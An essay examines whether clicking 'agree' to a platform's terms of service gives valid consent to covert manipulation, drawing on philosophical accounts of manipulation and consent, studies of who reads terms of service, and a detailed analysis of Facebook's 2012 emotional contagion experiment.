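# Does accepting the terms of service make covert platform manipulation acceptable?

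## Covert manipulation and the argument from accepted terms

The companies that run online platforms such as Facebook, TikTok and Uber choose which posts, offers, prices and messages each user sees, record how users respond, and change the service accordingly. They seldom tell users about specific changes. Some changes affect how people feel or what they choose, and when journalists or researchers reveal one, a common defence is that users agreed to it by accepting the terms of service, the standard contract (including the policies it refers to) that everyone must accept before using the platform.

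Covert manipulation is influence on a person's feelings, beliefs or choices that works around their judgement and that nobody discloses to them at the time. People defend it with the argument from accepted terms, which rests on several claims about consent. Each of these claims could be false even if the others are true.

### How platforms vary what users see

Someone who opens Facebook's news feed could in principle see thousands of posts. According to *The Social (Experiment) Network*, a teaching case from the National High School Ethics Bowl in the United States, Facebook's software cuts these to about a hundred and favours posts that will probably keep the user coming back. Ranking software of this kind typically predicts how likely a user is to click on, comment on or linger over each post, turns the predictions into a score, and sorts the posts by score. A platform can therefore hide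 a post without deleting it, because hardly anyone will scroll down to a post ranked nine-hundredth.

As Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum point out in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), sellers can also use personal data to set different prices for different customers. They can change the wording and setting of an offer too, for instance by adding a countdown clock or a note that a friend has bought the same item. Uber has done something similar with its drivers. A driver who tried to log off might get a message that another $10 would bring the day's earnings to $330, an arbitrary target the driver had not yet reached.

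### A/B tests

Companies run A/B tests to find out which version of a page or message works best. An A/B test shows randomly chosen groups of users different versions of a service and compares what they do. For example, an online shop that wants to know whether a green "Buy" button sells more than a grey one can show each visitor one of the two colours at random. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in age, income, mood and everything else, so if one group buys clearly more, the colour is the likely cause.

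The more visitors the shop has, the smaller the difference it can detect. If *n* people see each version and a share *p* of them buy, chance alone typically moves the gap between the groups by about √(2*p*(1−*p*)/*n*). With 500 people in each group and 5% of them buying, that is about 1.4 percentage points, so the shop would miss any modest effect. With 100,000 in each group, it is about 0.1 points, and a rise from 5.0% to 5.3% would be easy to detect. A large platform can therefore measure effects that no single user would notice, and has good reason to run many tests.

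Nobody is likely to feel wronged by a green button, but the same method can be used on things people care about. A company can test which of two warnings stops more customers from cancelling a subscription. In 2012 Facebook varied how many positive or negative posts hundreds of thousands of users saw, to learn whether moods spread through a social network.

The button test and the mood test have the same experimental structure, but they differ in what the versions do to people and in what users don't know. The shopper sees the button, can guess its purpose, and is unaware only that other shoppers see a grey one. The Facebook user could read every post in the feed and still not know that Facebook had skewed the selection. So a company can conceal an experiment without concealing the influence. This distinction is useful because most philosophical writing on manipulation concerns concealed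 influence.

### Hidden influence and careless influence

Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation. Most place it somewhere between rational persuasion, which offers people reasons, and coercion, which leaves them no acceptable alternative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) divides the main accounts into those that define manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure short of coercion. Two more specific proposals have shaped the debate about online platforms.

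Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weak points in how they decide. An influence is covert if the person is not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it by trying to work out what was influencing them. Persuasion and coercion, by contrast, happen in the open. Someone robbed at gunpoint knows why they are handing over their wallet, but a manipulated person who learns the truth discovers that they had misunderstood their own reasons for acting.

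Nobody is aware of every influence, so the test for hidden influence needs a limit. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's longer *Online Manipulation* (2019) sets one using the example of graphic health warnings on cigarette packets. Smokers may know nothing of the psychology behind the pictures, but they can guess roughly why the pictures are there and how they work, and the paper treats that as enough to make the influence open. If it emerged that the alcohol industry had bribed officials to introduce the warnings so that smokers would take up drinking instead, the influence would turn out to have been hidden. The paper applies the same standard to Uber. It counts maps that mixed current demand with predicted demand as manipulative because they misled drivers. Lining up the next ride before the current one ends does not clearly count, since drivers understand what is going on even if they dislike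 it.

Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, denies that manipulation has to be hidden. In one of his cases, borrowed from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, a father gets his daughter to cancel a trip to New York by repeatedly telling her how sick with fear her parents will be. She knows exactly what he is doing. In another, Zaire, a specialist in targeted advertising, is about to turn thirty and had no plans for children when advertisements for baby products start to fill her screen. She knows exactly why they are there, but they still make her doubt her decision.

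Klenk also thinks it is awkward that, on the hidden-influence view, whether someone was manipulated depends on how alert they were. If a car buyer sees through a salesman's ploy, the view implies that no manipulation took place. The view also seems to imply that people who could have spotted the trick share the blame for falling for it.

Susser and colleagues answer the open cases by saying that if someone tempts you openly, you were coerced if you could not resist, and persuaded by bad reasons if you could have resisted but did not. This is hard to defend, because few people would call a tempting drink coercion, and most people would name guilt trips and nagging among their first examples of manipulation. Their answer to the salesman case is stronger, because they distinguish manipulation, which has to succeed, from manipulative *practices*, which are strategies that a reasonable person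 should expect to succeed. A platform's practice can be manipulative in this sense even if a few users notice it.

Klenk's own proposal is that manipulation is careless influence. A manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, chooses a method of bringing it about, and does not care whether that method shows the person any reasons they may have for doing, thinking or feeling it. What matters is why the manipulator chose the method. Klenk's example is the meditation app Headspace, which sends users reminders to be mindful. If the designers chose the reminders because they help users see a reason to meditate, the reminders are not manipulative. If they would have sent them regardless, simply to keep people using the app, they are. (When Klenk turns this into a question about what the designers would have done, he has the answers the wrong way round, but the definition itself is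 clear.)

The two accounts differ on how much disclosure would help when platforms influence users covertly. If manipulation is hidden influence, the main problem is secrecy, and real openness would solve it. Susser and colleagues doubt that standard privacy notices are enough, because people can guard against an influence only if they know who is influencing them, how, and why. If manipulation is careless influence, disclosure may change very little. A company that runs an A/B test and keeps whichever version gets the most clicks has chosen its method without regard to users' reasons, even if it announces the test on its front page.

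For Klenk, even the green button is manipulation if the shop chose it purely because it increases sales. Susser and colleagues would probably disagree, since shoppers can guess why a button stands out. But the case is close, because they consider it plausibly manipulative for a cafeteria to put healthy food at eye level to steer its customers, and a bright button is fairly similar.

Covert manipulation, as defined at the start, is both undisclosed and indifferent to the person's judgement, so it will normally count as manipulation on either account. The argument from accepted terms can therefore be examined without deciding which account is right.

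Defenders of platforms sometimes argue instead that every feed must have some order, so users would be under some influence whatever the company did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a good reply. Passengers on a packed subway train cannot help bumping into one another, but that does not make it acceptable for one of them to deliberately bump a rival for a job out the door so that the rival misses the interview.

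Calling an influence manipulative does not show that it is wrong. Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation always does some harm, even when it leaves a person better off, because it interferes with their ability to decide for their own reasons. They accept that a large enough benefit could outweigh the harm, as when manipulating someone is the only way to save their life. Klenk and Hancock, in *Autonomy and online manipulation* (2019), disagree that manipulation always does this harm. They argue that a manipulated person can still be fully autonomous, and that only evidence, not a definition, could show that a technology reduces people's autonomy. Jongepier and Klenk, in *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022), warn against moving straight from "manipulative" to "immoral". Covert manipulation could therefore still be defended, most obviously by appeal to consent.

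### What consent does

Suppose you ask to borrow a friend's car. Until the friend agrees, you have a duty not to take it. Once they agree, that duty is gone, and driving off no longer wrongs them as taking the car without asking would have. Renzo (2022), in *Defective Normative Powers*, uses this case to explain a point on which philosophers broadly agree, that a person who consents temporarily gives up a right and so permits an act that would otherwise have wronged them. In *Was the Frog Prince Sexually Molested?*, a review of a book on consent, the legal philosopher Heidi Hurd observes that consent turns trespasses into dinner parties and batteries into football games.

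Renzo adds that taking the car might still be wrong overall, even with the friend's consent, for instance if your trip hardly matters and the friend's family badly needs the car that week. Consent removes one particular wrong done to the person who gives it, but any other objections to the act remain.

Consent also has to meet certain conditions before it permits anything. Dougherty (2021), in *Consent*, explains that philosophers debate how informed, free and competent the person must be, whether a private decision is enough or an outward sign is needed, and what determines the scope of the consent, which is the set of acts it permits. A friend who lends you a car to get to the airport has not agreed to let you take it on a week's holiday. Informed consent, the demanding version that medicine adopted in the twentieth century, is permission that a competent person gives freely, understanding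 what matters about the thing permitted.

The argument from accepted terms concerns consent *to* manipulation, which is different from consent obtained *by* manipulation. Many medical ethicists believe that the second kind is invalid, as when a surgeon frightens a patient into signing a form. But even if no one manipulated a user into accepting the terms, the question would remain whether that acceptance permits the company to manipulate them later.

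Moral permission also differs from legal protection. A contract can bind people who never read it, so a company may win a lawsuit because a user clicked "agree", even if it wronged that user. Conversely, the law may forbid a practice that users knowingly and willingly accepted. People who say "they agreed to the terms" often do not make clear whether they mean that the company is legally protected or that it did nothing morally wrong. This section examines the moral claim.

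### The argument in four premises

Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. Accepting the terms of service is informed and free consent.
2. The terms cover the practice in question.
3. Consent given in advance can extend to influence that stays hidden.
4. Consent is enough to make the practice acceptable.

If all four are true, the practice is acceptable even though the company told nobody about it at the time.

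Much of this argument usually goes unstated, as in NHSEB's teaching case. There, defenders of the 2012 study reason that users agree to changes in their news feeds when they accept the terms, so Facebook had the permission it needed, whether or not users knew about the experiment or even that they had consented. The first two premises are more or less explicit, while the other two are left implicit. The idea that users can consent without knowing it already casts doubt on the first premise.

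The argument needs every premise, and different practices put different ones in doubt. Someone could grant that clicking "agree" is real consent and still deny that it covered a psychological experiment. The argument needs the third premise because the manipulation is covert. If an influence works only while people are unaware of it, a company cannot ask for permission at the time without spoiling the effect, so it has to get permission beforehand and in fairly general terms. It is far from obvious that consent given this way covers what the company later does. The borrowed car example raises a problem for the fourth premise, because the family still has reason to object even though the owner agrees.

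The argument also applies equally to trivial and serious manipulation. If the terms are broad enough, a single click covers changes to the colour of a button, the price of a flight and the emotional tone of a feed. Defenders may regard that as a strength, but it means that the argument, if it works, would justify much more than most people who use it have in mind.

Rejecting the argument from accepted terms would not show that every undisclosed test is wrong. Consent matters where an act would otherwise wrong somebody, and a shop that tests two button colours violates no right of its customers, so it does not need their permission. A test that does affect people's moods or choices might still be justified on grounds other than consent, but the company would have to provide that justification and could not simply cite users' acceptance of the terms.

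## Whether clicking "agree" is informed and free consent

The first premise is that clicking "agree" meets the standard of informed and free consent. *Recovering the History of Informed Consent* (Sedenberg and Hoffmann, 2016) traces that standard through official documents on research with human subjects. The Nuremberg Code of 1947, which came out of the trial of Nazi doctors, called voluntary consent "absolutely essential" and required that subjects know and understand enough to make an enlightened decision. In 1971 the US health department required researchers to give subjects, among other things, a fair explanation of the procedures and risks, an offer to answer questions, and a reminder that they could withdraw at any time. The Belmont Report, the 1979 statement of principles behind American research ethics, warned that a rushed or disorganised explanation can impair a person's ability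 to make an informed choice, and added that researchers may sometimes need to test whether subjects have understood.

Someone who joins a social network gets a button and a link to the terms of service. Nobody explains the terms, answers questions or checks that the person understands them, so it matters how readable the document is and whether people open it.

### What the terms are like to read

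Kang and McCosker (2026) collected the terms of 13 platforms between May and December 2025 for *Analysis of Terms of Service on Social Media Platforms*. Mastodon's were the shortest at 2,055 words, and Reddit's and TikTok's were the longest at 7,395 and 7,398. At an average adult's silent reading speed of about 238 words a minute, Reddit's terms take about 31 minutes to read and Mastodon's take about nine.

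These times leave out the other policies that the terms usually incorporate. In the Hastings Center's *Clicking 'Accept' Is Not Informed Consent*, the bioethicist Craig Klugman discusses an experiment in which LinkedIn varied its "People You May Know" suggestions for 20 million users over five years to see how this affected their chances of getting a job. LinkedIn's main user agreement was 14 pages long, but Klugman counts 46 pages with the privacy policy, the cookie policy and the rest. The sentence he quotes about research is in the privacy policy.

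Kang and McCosker used seven standard formulas to estimate how hard the terms are to read. One of the best known, the Flesch–Kincaid grade, gives the years of American schooling a reader needs, calculated as 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59. Reddit's terms average 29 words per sentence, and their grade of 16.0 corresponds to the end of a four-year degree. The lowest grade was Mastodon's 11.8, roughly the end of secondary school, and the highest was Spotify's 18.5.

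These readability formulas are crude. If Reddit cut the sentences in its terms to 15 words but kept the vocabulary, the grade level would fall to about 10.5, though the legal content would be no easier to grasp. The formulas also give different results. One of the seven puts YouTube's terms at the level of a ten-year-old and WhatsApp's at grade 42. Still, most of the formulas place most of the documents at university level.

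Kang and McCosker also counted uses of 30 vague or non-committal terms, such as "may", "certain", "affiliates" and "from time to time". These make up between 2.9% (Pinterest) and 7.2% (LinkedIn) of the words. This is their weakest measurement, because the list includes "services" and "information", which a platform can hardly avoid, and they did not check whether each use was vague. But "may" matters for consent, because when a company writes that it *may* use data for research, even a careful reader cannot tell whether it does, how often, or what it studies.

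### Who reads them

The best evidence about real behaviour comes from *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2009), which followed 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 companies that sold software online. The study used records of which pages each visitor opened, in what order and for how long. It separated likely buyers from people who had come for a manual or to watch an advertisement. Only one or two in every thousand likely buyers had the licence agreement open for at least one second, and most of those read only a small part of it.

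Marotta-Wurgler's *Will Increased Disclosure Help?* tracked 47,399 households across 81 software sellers and found that displaying the licence more prominently made shoppers only about 0.36 percent more likely to view it.

In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016) invented a social network called NameDrop and asked 543 undergraduates to sign up. A "quick join" option let them accept the privacy policy without seeing it, and 74% took it. Everyone had to go through the terms of service, which take about 16 minutes to read. The average student spent 51 seconds on them, half spent 14 seconds or less, and 93% agreed. The terms said that NameDrop would share users' data with the US National Security Agency and that users would hand over their first-born child as payment. Ninety-eight percent of the students missed these clauses.

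In *Older Adults and "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2022) repeated the experiment with 500 Americans aged 50 and over, asking for a kidney instead of a child. This time 77.6% skipped the privacy policy and 83.4% accepted the terms. The median time spent on the terms was 32 seconds, enough to read about 130 of the 4,741 words. When the researchers asked about concerns afterwards, four people mentioned the kidney.

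The experiments probably make people look a little more careless than they are. The older participants thought they were reviewing an unreleased site and knew they could delete the account afterwards, so they had less reason than usual to be careful. Some participants may also have noticed a clause without mentioning it. Eighty-three people refused the terms, but they had spent no longer on them than the people who agreed, so few of them can have refused because of what they read. The software shoppers, who were deciding how to spend their own money, looked at the terms even less often.

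People say they read more of the terms than the experiment suggests. In a companion survey, older adults said they had spent around 12 or 13 minutes on the terms of sites such as Facebook and YouTube. Participants in the experiment complained that policies were long, boring and a hassle, and some said they were in a hurry to get into the site. Even *Defending Form Contract Consent*, a later defence of agreement to unread contracts, grants that reading them is most likely irrational for consumers.

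Length and layout partly explain why people don't read the terms. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch describe an experiment by Steinfeld (2016) in which almost 80% of the people who saw only a checkbox and a link never opened the link. Those who saw a 451-word statement on the page itself spent close to a minute on it, long enough to read about half. A company that wanted users to know one particular thing would therefore have a decent chance of informing them with a short statement on the page.

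### How much a person has to understand

Someone who skips the terms still knows that they are opening an account with a company that wants to make money from it, and perhaps that software chooses what they see. Bioethicists disagree about how much more someone must know to consent.

The most influential demanding standard for informed consent comes from Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp's *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986). They define informed consent as autonomous authorisation, in which a person intentionally authorises someone to do something, with substantial understanding and without anyone else controlling the decision. To have substantial understanding, a patient need not know how an anaesthetic works, but must grasp the facts that matter to the decision, including what they are authorising. Faden and Beauchamp distinguish this from a second sense of "informed consent",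 which is whatever satisfies an institution's rules. A patient who signs a hospital form without looking at it has consented only in the second sense.

Suppose a platform's terms contain the clause "We may change which posts you see in order to study how they affect your mood." A user who clicks "agree" without ever seeing this clause has not autonomously authorised the study, because nobody can intentionally authorise something they have never heard of. The click meets only the platform's requirements for consent, and perhaps a court's.

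A defender of platforms can reply that this standard would condemn a good deal of ordinary medicine. Many patients in clinical trials do not understand the risks, or even that their treatment is experimental. Joseph Millum and Danielle Bromwich, in *Informed Consent* (2021), conclude that the standard is wrong. They argue that researchers must disclose a lot, because withholding relevant facts is an illegitimate way of controlling someone's decision. But subjects need to understand only that they are giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what they are consenting to. A patient who heard the risks but did not take them in may still have given valid consent.

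An unread clause does not meet even this standard. The user knows that they are agreeing to something and could close the page instead, but not that the terms allow experiments on their mood. The clause might help the platform meet its duty to disclose, if publishing a sentence it expects nobody to read counts as disclosure, but it does not help the user understand what they are agreeing to. The platform's best reply is that the user understood they were agreeing to the terms, whatever those contained.

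Franklin Miller and Alan Wertheimer, in *Preface to a Theory of Consent Transactions* (2010), consider the position of the person asking for consent, who cannot see into the other person's head. Both people benefit from being able to make agreements without first testing that person's understanding. On their view, one may act on someone's consent despite gaps in that person's understanding, provided one has treated them fairly and responded reasonably to their sign of consent. Fairness requires more explanation in some transactions than in others. A surgeon, for example, owes a patient more explanation than the seller of a used bicycle owes a buyer.

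Of the three accounts, this is the most favorable to platforms, since nobody could run a large website that tested each new user on its terms. But under this account, what the company knows also matters. A platform that records what users click on can easily find out how long they keep the terms open. If the typical visit lasts 14 seconds, the platform cannot reasonably take a click to mean that the user accepts mood experiments. It could have mentioned the experiments in one sentence on the sign-up page, and if it chose not to, it is hard to call the transaction fair.

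### Blanket assent and its limits

Lawyers faced unread contracts long before the internet, because businesses used printed forms. In *The Common Law Tradition* (1960), the American legal theorist Karl Llewellyn suggested dropping the pretence that customers agree to each clause. In his view, they specifically agree to the few points they have discussed, such as the price, and to the general type of deal. They also give blanket assent to any other terms that are not unreasonable or indecent and do not undercut the points discussed. Similarly, a diner who orders a set menu accepts dishes that nobody has described, including ones they dislike, but not food that no reasonable diner would expect.

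Hillman and Rachlinski conclude in *Standard Form Contracting in the Electronic Age* that Llewellyn's idea should also apply to online contracts, as should the legal doctrines that protect customers from grossly unfair or unexpected terms.

Blanket assent fits how people behave, and it gives the first premise some support. It plausibly covers a test of two page layouts, which most users would not mind if they heard about it. Whether it covers the mood clause depends on whether the clause is unreasonable. The user's click cannot settle that, because the limit on unreasonable terms exists to protect people from terms they never saw. A defender therefore has to show that mood experiments are a reasonable thing for a social network to do, and that argument depends very little on the user's consent.

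Barnett (2002), in *Consenting to Form Contracts*, gives consent a larger role. He thinks people distrust form contracts because they assume a contract is a kind of promise, and it is hard to see how anyone could promise to keep to a clause they have not read. In his theory, a contract rests on a visible sign that someone intends to be legally bound, and clicking "agree" is such a sign, whatever the person had in mind. Barnett accepts that courts may need to examine some terms in forms more closely than negotiated terms.

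The usual exception is for terms that a signer would not expect. *What We Consent to When We Consent to Form Contracts* (Ching, 2024) describes views ranging from the claim that people consent to everything except "the radically unexpected" to the claim that they consent only to what they specifically negotiated. Ching argues that they consent to pay the market price. This would cover the mood clause only if taking part in experiments were part of the price of a free service, and it would be odd to count it as part of the price if users did not know about it.

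If the test is what users expect, platforms can ask them. *The No-Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law* proposes that companies find out what customers think a contract contains, then use a prominent box to warn them only about terms that are worse than they expect. The paper also reports a field experiment on what users expected Facebook's terms to contain. Under this proposal, a platform would ask a sample of users whether they thought its terms allowed mood experiments. If most did not, the platform would put that term in the box, and it would then have a much stronger case that users who clicked "agree" had consented to it.

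Economists have offered a different defence, arguing that most customers don't need to read the terms because a few careful ones do. A seller who cannot tell the careful customers from the rest has to offer everyone terms that the careful ones will accept. Bakos and colleagues collected their browsing data to test this "informed minority" argument. Schwartz and Wilde's 1979 paper, which set out the argument for contract terms, gives a numerical example in which one third of buyers are informed. In the browsing data, at most 0.2% were. Bakos and colleagues estimate that a software company would lose less money by driving away all these readers than by offering a single customer-friendly term, a promise of maintenance and support. This would probably still be true with ten times as many readers.

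They point out that sellers might still behave well to protect their reputations. Shoppers opened the licence more often when the seller was small or the product was freeware, which suggests they trusted the better-known names. That trust makes sense for faults customers eventually notice, such as software that keeps crashing. But users do not notice covert manipulation, so a company can do a lot of it and keep its good reputation.

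Margaret Jane Radin, a legal scholar and the author of *Boilerplate* (2013), thinks all these defences start from a mistake. Omri Ben-Shahar, who disagrees with her, summarises her view in his review *Regulation Through Boilerplate*: fine print is not a contract, and people give it no real consent, "not even 'blanket assent'". In her view, sheer ignorance rules out consent, as coercion and fraud do. Someone who does not know they are giving up a right has not agreed to give it up, and inventing a special kind of assent for such cases weakens the idea of consent. Kar and Radin, in *Pseudo-Contract & Shared Meaning Analysis*, add that everyone knows people rarely read this text and would not understand it if they did. Many courts and scholars have responded by loosening their standard for assent.

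On Radin's view, the mood clause permits nothing, however openly the company words it. Taken strictly, her view implies the same about an unread clause that lets the platform sort the feed, which seems too strong. A diner who orders the set menu without knowing the dishes still consents to them, because she knows roughly what sort of thing will arrive. Most people who join a social network to keep up with friends have no idea that the company might try to change their mood in order to study it. Someone can therefore reject Radin's general claim and accept blanket assent for ordinary terms, but still agree with her about this clause.

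### Freedom to refuse

Now imagine a user who does read the mood clause and dislikes it. Kang and McCosker searched all 13 sets of terms for ways to refuse and found the same one everywhere, which is to stay off the service or close the account. None of the terms promised separate choices for separate uses of data, or a way to withdraw consent to one practice while keeping the rest. (Kang and McCosker studied the documents rather than the sign-up screens and settings menus, so the products themselves may be more flexible.)

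An all-or-nothing offer is not coercion in itself. A concert hall that admits only people who let staff search their bags forces nobody to do anything, and anyone who declines is no worse off than before. A person thinking of joining a new network is in much the same position. However, the concert hall has a reason to search everyone who comes in, whereas a network could run without mood experiments or leave objectors out of them. The click also doesn't show what users think of the experiments, because anyone who wants an account has to accept them.

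Refusing a platform's terms becomes harder once someone has joined. A network is useful because other people are on it, and anyone who leaves alone loses touch with them and perhaps loses years of messages and photographs as well. A hundred friends might all be happy to move elsewhere together, yet each stays because the other ninety-nine do. Continued use therefore doesn't show that people accept a platform's practices, since they may stay only because leaving would be worse for them than putting up with those practices.

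Consent can be valid even when refusing would have serious consequences. Patients with a burst appendix can freely agree to surgery, although refusing might kill them. But the surgeon did not cause the appendicitis and offers the only treatment. The platform chose to make anyone who refuses its experiments also give up their friends' posts, and it could let people refuse the experiments and still see those posts.

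The pressure to agree is greatest when the terms change after someone has joined. Under Bluesky's terms, anyone who keeps using the service agrees to the updated version, and under Instagram's, a user who disagrees with an update can delete their account. Someone may join a platform whose terms do not mention experiments, spend years building up contacts there, and then find that the company has added a clause allowing them and counts continued use as consent.

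Schaer (2017), in *Living Labs*, describes an experiment on SOFISwiki, an online database of more than 50,000 social science research projects in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. The database depended on researchers to keep it up to date, and Schaer's team wanted to know what would motivate them to contribute more. When users logged in, they landed on a page of statistics about their own projects, such as how many views each had received. The software randomly assigned users to different versions of this page and logged everything they did. Users contributed more when the page credited them by name for a project's good viewing figures.

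Before the experiment started, the team released new terms of use that included a paragraph about online experiments, and users saw a pop-up notice that the site and its terms were changing. The notice did not describe the experiment in detail. Users who did not want to take part had to stop using the database, because continuing to use it counted as accepting the new terms.

This case supports the first premise better than most. The terms mentioned experiments, users got a notice, and seeing how many people had looked at their project was unlikely to hurt anyone. Schaer is still uneasy. He asks whether people ought to know that they are part of an experiment, and what became of their freedom to stay out of it. He admits that most of these questions occurred to the team only late in the experiment or while analysing the data. The support desk noticed no significant rise in enquiries, and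 users seemed to carry on as usual, but they would have done so whether they had agreed to the experiment or had closed the pop-up without reading it.

Schaer said so little because users who knew the hypothesis might have behaved differently and spoiled the results. That is a real problem with explaining an experiment, but it does not explain why nobody could opt out. If objectors leave before the software assigns anyone to a group, the comparison between groups is still fair, and the researchers lose only some confidence that the results apply to people who opt out. Schaer's team could have given objectors the ordinary login page and learned nearly as much.

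Consent also requires competence, so children would remain a problem even on a platform with a generous opt-out. Kang and McCosker estimate that 12- and 13-year-olds read aloud at 120 to 128 words a minute, so Reddit's terms would take them about an hour, and the text is at the level of a final-year university student. A child who finished it might still be unable to judge what a mood experiment could do to them. A platform that picks users at random will include teenagers unless it takes care to exclude them. Asking parents to agree on a child's behalf, as some laws require for younger children, helps only if the parents know what they are agreeing to. The adults who joined NameDrop typically spent about half a minute on its terms, and most of them agreed to give up a kidney.

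## Whether the terms cover the practice: Facebook's emotion experiment

Even if clicking "agree" is informed and free consent, it permits only what the terms cover. Defenders of platforms rarely say which words in the terms they rely on. Three researchers came close in a 2014 scientific journal article on how Facebook had changed the emotional content of people's news feeds. They wrote that users had given informed consent by agreeing to Facebook's Data Use Policy, which described what the company did with personal information.

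### What Facebook did

Adam Kramer, a data scientist at Facebook, ran the experiment from 11 to 18 January 2012. He wrote it up with Jeffrey Hancock, a professor at Cornell University, and Jamie Guillory, who had been Hancock's graduate student. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reports a test of whether people catch moods from posts alone. Psychologists had already shown in the laboratory that people catch moods from people they meet. Some researchers expected happy posts to have the opposite effect online, because a friend's good news might make a reader's own life look dull.

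Facebook's software picked 689,003 people at random from those who used the site in English. Kramer and colleagues report no minimum age. A word-counting program then labelled the posts in these people's feeds, without any researcher reading them. A post was positive if it contained at least one word from a list of positive words, and negative if it contained at least one from a negative list. *Emotional Contagion*, part of the social research textbook *Bit by Bit*, gives "happy" and "sad" as examples.

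Each time a user in one group loaded the feed, every positive post had a 10% to 90% chance of being omitted, depending on the person's user ID. For another group, the software omitted negative posts in the same way. It added nothing to anyone's feed. An omitted post might appear the next time the person looked, and it stayed on the friend's own page throughout. Private messages were unaffected.

Removing posts changes a feed whatever their mood, so each experimental group needed a control group that lost a similar number of posts at random. The control groups had to lose different amounts because 46.8% of posts contained a positive word and only 22.4% a negative one. Someone who lost 10% of the positive posts in their feed should be compared with someone who lost 4.68% of all posts, and someone who lost 10% of the negative posts with someone who lost 2.24% of all posts.

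In a public statement that the legal scholar James Grimmelmann reprinted in The Laboratorium's *Parsing The Facebook Study's Authorship and Review* (2014), Kramer described the change as "very minimally deprioritizing a small percentage of content". That is fair for people at the 10% end. But by the same arithmetic, someone with a 90% chance of losing each positive post would have missed about 42 of every 100 posts in a typical viewing.

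### What the results show

About 620,000 of the participants posted that week, and they wrote more than 122 million words. Kramer and colleagues calculated the share of each person's words that were positive or negative. Among people who saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words fell by 0.1 percentage points and the share of negative words rose by 0.04. Among people who saw fewer negative posts, the share of negative words fell by 0.07 points and the share of positive words rose by 0.06. People also wrote less when the software hid emotional posts, by 3.3% for positive posts and 0.3% for negative ones.

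A fall of 0.1 percentage points is about one fewer positive word per thousand. The average participant wrote roughly 200 words that week, so this is about one word for every five people. Kramer and colleagues argue that the effect still matters at Facebook's scale. They estimate that even the smallest of these effects would have changed hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day in early 2013.

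But word counts are a poor guide to how people feel. "I am not happy," for example, contains a positive word. *Staking out the unclear ethical terrain of online social experiments* (Puschmann and Bozdag, 2014) notes that researchers originally tested the method on diaries and other traditional writing, which is much longer than a status update. The Atlantic's *Everything We Know About Facebook's Secret Mood Manipulation Experiment* quotes the psychologist John Grohol's complaint that the researchers trusted their tools too much and did not discuss the limitations.

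People may also copy the tone of what they read without feeling any different. Kramer and colleagues reply that copying alone cannot explain why people used more positive words when the software hid negative posts. This reply fails because hiding negative posts raises the share of positive posts in the feed, so someone who only copied the feed's tone would also use more positive words.

The averages could also hide serious effects on a few people. Hunter (2014), in *Consent and ethics in Facebook's emotional manipulation study*, points out that the data would not have captured a suicide. The data also contain no information about the roughly 70,000 participants who posted nothing that week.

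The experiment is good evidence that Facebook slightly changed what people wrote, but weak evidence that it changed how they felt. The question of consent remains. As Hunter says, the risk has to be judged without knowing the results, and Facebook didn't know how large the effect would be when it set out to learn whether it could change people's moods.

### Which policy users had accepted

Kramer and colleagues make their claim about consent in one sentence of the paper, straight after explaining that no researcher saw any text. They write that the work was therefore consistent with Facebook's Data Use Policy, to which all users agree before they create an account, "constituting informed consent for this research". The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* required a statement that all participants had given informed consent, which helps to explain the sentence. Goel (2014) reported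 in the *New York Times* that Facebook also said users consent to this kind of manipulation when they agree to its terms.

In May 2012, four months after the experiment, Facebook added a clause to its policy allowing it to use information "for internal operations, including troubleshooting, data analysis, testing, research and service improvement". People who looked up the policy in June 2014 found this clause, which seemed to cover the experiment. The journalist Kashmir Hill discovered when Facebook had added it by comparing the policy with the previous version. Benton's *Facebook Added 'Research' To User Agreement 4 Months After Emotion Manipulation Study* summarises her report.

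The policy in force in January 2012 dated from 7 September 2011 and ran to about 12 pages, according to *Facebook's New Privacy Policy (Version from September 7)* (Fuchs, 2011). *In re: Facebook (Psychological Study)*, by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, sets out the policy's main contents. Facebook wrote that it might use people's information to keep the site secure, provide location services, measure how well advertisements worked, and make suggestions, such as whom to add as a friend. The policy did not mention research, testing or analysis.

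Facebook does not seem to have added the word "research" to cover up the experiment. Erin Egan, its chief privacy officer for policy, announced the changes in *Enhancing Transparency In Our Data Use Policy* (2012) and explained that the Irish data protection regulator had audited the company and encouraged it to give more detail about how it used information. Her note covers cookies, new privacy tools and the timeline feature. It doesn't mention research, so a user who read it would still have had to read the detailed list of changes to learn about the new clause.

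Facebook rejected the whole objection, telling reporters that it had always asked permission to use people's information "to provide and enhance the services we offer" and that it was "complete fiction" to suggest it had done research without permission. It added that companies use customer information to improve their services whether or not the word "research" is in the privacy policy. Vincent (2014) gives the full statement in *Facebook added 'research' clause to user agreement 4 months after experiments began*.

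The argument that the terms covered the experiment has some merit. Facebook's 2011 policy also had a general sentence about using information "in connection with the services and features" it provided, and the news feed is one of those features. Kramer and colleagues describe the experiment partly as a test of whether emotional posts are more engaging. The finding that people write less when such posts are removed from their feeds is useful to a company that depends on people posting.

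If "provide and enhance the services" covers this experiment, it covers almost anything Facebook might do to its users in the hope of learning something useful. Nobody who accepted that wording could have worked out which practices it allowed.

The later clause would have helped Facebook more, though Puschmann and Bozdag report that experts disagree about whether even it covers an experiment like this one. One difficulty is the phrase "internal operations", since the researchers were investigating a general question about human psychology and published the answer. Chiong (2014), in *Informed consent in social media research*, observes that there would have been no controversy if Facebook had studied the same thing purely for its own purposes. But it would be strange to rest the case against Facebook on publication, which didn't change what anyone saw in their feed in January 2012.

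### Using data and changing the feed

Hunter raises a more fundamental objection by separating two things that would normally need consent, getting access to people's data and manipulating their feeds. The policy deals with data, and he thinks Facebook and the researchers were more or less in the right on that part. The researchers worked with anonymised information, and hospitals audit their own practice on similar terms. His only objection about data access is that they called such thin agreement "informed consent".

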